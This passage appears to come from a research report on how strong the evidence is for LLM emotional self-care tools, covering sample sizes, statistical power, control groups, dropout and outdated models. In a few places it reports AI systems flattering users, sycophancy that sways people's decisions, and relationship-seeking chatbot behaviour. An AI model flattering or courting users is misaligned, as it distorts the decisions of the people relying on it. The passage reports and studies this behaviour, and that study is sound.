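Researchers could test this better by recruiting people who already face such a conversation, such as telling a parent that they are moving abroad. They could randomly assign participants to rehearse with a chatbot, rehearse with a friend, write a plan for the same length of time, or do nothing special. A few weeks later, they would ask both the participant and the other person how the conversation went. The other person's view matters because participants may misjudge themselves. After training with Rehearsal, people rated themselves as more forceful than the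 control group did, even though they had used fewer threats.

The researchers could also save the simulated replies and compare them with what the other person actually said, to see whether the simulation predicted the reaction or whether rehearsing helped even though it didn't. They could then study a second conversation some months later to see whether the skill had lasted.

Researchers would also need to count the conversations that never took place, because rehearsing might give some people the confidence to talk and others a reason to keep putting it off. An analysis of only those who went ahead would leave out people who practised repeatedly but never had the conversation.

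## How strong the studies are and whom they cover

Most research on AI tools for emotional self-care consists of small studies of young adults. The best count comes from the scoping review by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, of 45 papers on tools that use an LLM to help people track, understand or manage their emotions. A scoping review describes the research in a field but doesn't combine the results into one estimate of how well the tools work.

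### How the review chose its papers

Liu and colleagues searched three computing databases and one medical database for papers published between January 2020 and June 2026. Each paper had to contain a term such as "LLM" or "GPT" and another such as "emotion regulation", "self-reflection" or "mood tracking". The search found 2,155 records, or 1,907 without duplicates. Two reviewers independently read every title and abstract, and a third settled disagreements. All three then read the remaining 93 papers in full and rejected 48. Of the rejected papers, 20 described tools for other purposes, 14 had no user study, 13 were proposals, reviews or similar papers, and one used an LLM only in a minor role.

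Nearly all of the 45 remaining papers test something the researchers built, and only three evaluate an existing tool. The review also left out preprints, papers in languages other than English and most commercial apps.

The review therefore omits most studies of ordinary chatbot use, including the one by Capel and colleagues and the UK trial of advice from GPT-4o. Its search terms did not include "advice", "self-care" or "loneliness". The review is a good guide to research on purpose-built tools, but some of the strongest evidence on ChatGPT comes from larger trials outside it.

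### Who took part

| Feature | Studies (of 45) |
|---|---|
| 25 participants or fewer | 27 |
| More than 100 participants | 4 |
| Within-subjects design | 35 |
| Separate groups compared | 7 |
| Lasted less than a week | 17 |
| Participants under 18 | 1 |
| Participants over 60 | 1 |
| General participants without a particular mental health problem or source of stress | 32 |

The figure of 27 may be one too high, because the review counts a tool for angry mobile gamers among the small studies but lists 53 participants for it elsewhere. Another study had three participants, who tested a tool that wrote diary entries from their phone screenshots. The only study of people over 60 had two participants, with an average age of 85, who tried a talking robot.

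Of the 35 studies that reported ages, 33 covered adults between 18 and 40. Liu and colleagues add that most participants came from universities. They argue that these participants are used to LLMs and can work around a confusing interface or a false answer, so a tool that suits them may not suit older people outside universities.

The shortage of teenagers in the studies is probably more serious than the shortage of older people, because far more teenagers turn to chatbots for support. The review's only study of people under 18 had 21 participants. People in distress also use chatbots for support more than others do, but only 11 of the 45 studies recruited people who were under particular stress, had a mental health problem or were at risk of one.

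The studies are less Western than HCI research usually is. Linxen (2021) found that 73% of findings at CHI, the field's main conference, were based on Western participants. In the review, 21 of the 45 studies came from East Asia (11 of them from China) and four came from India. None came from Africa or Latin America.

### What a study of 20 people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They usually call a result significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. The number of people they need then depends on the size of the effect, which they often measure in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary.

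For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about 15.7 divided by the square of the difference. For one group measured twice, it is about half that, plus one or two people in small studies.

| Difference, in standard deviations | One group measured twice | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 20 people | About 37 in each |
| 0.40 | 52 people | 100 in each |
| 0.20 | About 200 people | About 390 in each |
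| 0.09 | About 970 people | About 1,940 in each |

A before-and-after study of 20 people can reliably detect only changes of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, enough to move an average person to about the 75th percentile. By comparison, students who used Flourish for six weeks ended up a third of a standard deviation higher in positive mood than those on the waiting list. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests planning for a difference of 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate, because that is about the average effect in psychology.

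The first column of results uses the standard deviation of people's changes, which can differ from the standard deviation of their scores. If r is the correlation between people's first and second scores, a study of 20 people can detect a change of 0.66 × √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations of the scores. This is 0.66 when r is 0.5 and 0.42 when r is 0.8, so a small study can detect smaller changes if its questionnaire gives stable scores.

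Taking many measurements from each person also helps. *Time-dependent facilitation of homologous actions*, an unrelated laboratory study, used 20 people per experiment and gives the same threshold of 0.66. But each person completed more than 500 trials, whereas someone testing a journaling app may fill in only two questionnaires.

The last row of the table uses the difference that Luettgau and colleagues found just after the conversations in the UK trial. They could detect it with only 256 people in the control group because they compared changes in well-being, which varied much less than well-being scores. Judging from the width of their interval, a similar trial with two equal groups would need roughly 400 people in each. Even that is far more people than most of the 45 studies had.

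### Why small studies can exaggerate benefits

A small study can miss a real benefit, and if it finds a significant one, its estimate is likely to be too high. Brysbaert calculates that in a study comparing 20 people with themselves, a measured effect must be larger than 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose a mood diary really improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, and 50 teams each test it on 20 people. Most will find nothing significant. If only the teams that find a significant improvement publish, every published estimate will be more than twice the true effect.

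This may be happening in HCI more generally. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, analysed CHI papers that reported effect sizes and found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The median sample was 28.5 for within-subjects comparisons and 50 for comparisons between groups. They also cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers had based their sample size on a power analysis. Samples were already small at the 2014 conference, where the most common number of participants in a paper was 12, according to Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*.

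Small samples are reasonable when researchers only want to know whether a tool works technically and whether people will use it. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) suggests 8 to 20 people for a pilot study and at least 30 for an evaluation. But 30 people are too few to detect most plausible effects on well-being.

*What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (2026) points out that formal definitions and reporting rules for pilot and feasibility studies exist in health research but are rare in HCI. Readers may therefore mistake an early test for an evaluation. Five of the eight CHI papers in the review by Liu and colleagues were extended abstracts, which often present early work.

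### Compared with what?

A before-and-after study with no comparison group can't show whether a tool caused an improvement, even if the sample is large. People often try a self-care tool when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a few weeks later without it. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, loneliness fell even among students on the waiting list, which the researchers attributed to students getting to know people over the term.

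The review's label "within-subjects" also covers stronger designs, so the 35 studies are not equally weak. In one study, each person wrote one journal entry with AI help and another without it. This allows a comparison, although the order of the two sessions can still affect the result. The label also includes Augmentiary, whose researchers interviewed users and didn't measure changes in scores.

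The right comparison depends on the question:

- A group that does nothing shows whether people would have improved anyway.
- A group with a notebook shows whether the AI adds anything to writing.
- A group that talks to a friend shows whether the AI can match ordinary support.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to reflect on their careers with an AI or in a plain journal. Both groups did the same activities and wrote nearly the same amount, so the amount of writing could not explain a difference between them. But of the 222 people assigned to the AI in two studies, only 185 started a conversation. Comparing only those 185 with everyone in the journal group would lose part of the benefit of random assignment, because the people who never started may have been busier or less motivated.

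Few trials compare a chatbot with a friend or another person. One exception is the two-week student trial reported by UBC News, which compared a chatbot with a fellow student and with a journal.

### Novelty, politeness and dropout

People can enjoy a tool because it is new. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but this effect shrank by 0.12 points with each session, and there was no lasting benefit for well-being. The 17 studies in the review that lasted less than a week could have measured the early improvement and missed the decline.

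Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Luettgau and colleagues suggest this as one reason people who reported following advice also reported feeling better. The pressure to please is probably stronger when the interviewer built the app.

Some outcomes would be weak measures of well-being even if everyone answered honestly. A person can find an app easy to use, enjoy it and feel understood without becoming any less anxious. For the self-writing diary, the researchers tested accuracy by comparing its entries with those the three participants had written themselves. That comparison can show whether the software described their days correctly, but not whether reading the entries helped them.

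Long studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) answered. Those who had become lonelier or lost interest may have been less likely to reply. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the missing people that are hard to check.

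### Old models

Of the 45 papers, 38 appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026, but most used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, or models of similar age or older. Eight used GPT-4, six GPT-3.5 and two GPT-2. Only one used GPT-5. Five did not name their model, so no one can repeat those studies exactly. A model is usually out of date by the time researchers have built an app with it, tested the app for a month and published the results.

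How much this matters depends on what the study found. These findings probably depend mostly on the model:

- how accurate its advice is
- whether it asks for missing information
- how often it flatters people
- how well an image matches a prompt

Newer models aren't necessarily better at all of these, as the comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 by Kumar and colleagues suggests.

Other findings probably depend more on the user than on the model. People leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. A better model can ask for those facts but can't work them out from an incomplete message. People also confide in software partly because it won't gossip or think less of them, which would be true of any model. Painters who relax by making decisions will lose some of that benefit if a machine makes the decisions, however good its pictures are.

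Whether people wanted the conversation also matters. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, researchers told one group to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT every day, and 43.1% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 9.6% among people who could talk about anything. A trial that assigns personal topics therefore tests conversations that most people would have much less often by choice.

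Many findings depend on both the users and the model. People may always like agreement, for example, but the model determines how much of it they get. Researchers can separate the two by giving similar people different models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,510 people in which those who could consult a chatbot were randomly assigned GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. If both models affect decisions in the same way, the result is more likely to hold for the next model too. In the larger version of the UK trial, people followed advice from all three models at similar rates, which is some evidence that this finding would hold for other models.

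### What small qualitative studies do well

A questionnaire can measure only what its designers thought to include. Few designers would have asked whether someone enjoys a meditation more after forgetting the prompt they wrote for it, as participant P9 did in the study by Capel and colleagues. A standard satisfaction scale would not have revealed that one person Siddals and colleagues interviewed had learned to avoid words that might trigger a safety warning. That finding matters to anyone who designs such warnings, even if only a few users avoid words this way.

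Small samples are good for finding fairly common problems. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a study of a proposed wildfire tool, cites earlier work showing that 5 to 15 people can reveal many of the problems users have understanding a system. Its researchers used a meeting of seven people to find such concerns and did not claim that the group represented the public.

Small studies are good for discovering ordinary practices but very poor for ruling out rare dangers. If one in 20 users rehearses difficult conversations with AI, a random group of 29 people, the number in Capel and colleagues' study, would have a 77% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 users suffers a serious harm, the chance of finding a case falls to about 3%. Real samples are also not random, and people may hide what embarrasses them, as P8 partly did with his stories.

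Interviews can also suggest why something happens. P27's account of Replika and her friends can't prove that Replika replaced them, but it suggests what a larger study should count, such as messages to friends or evenings spent with other people. The French trial of daily AI conversations, for example, recorded how often people ate dinner alone.
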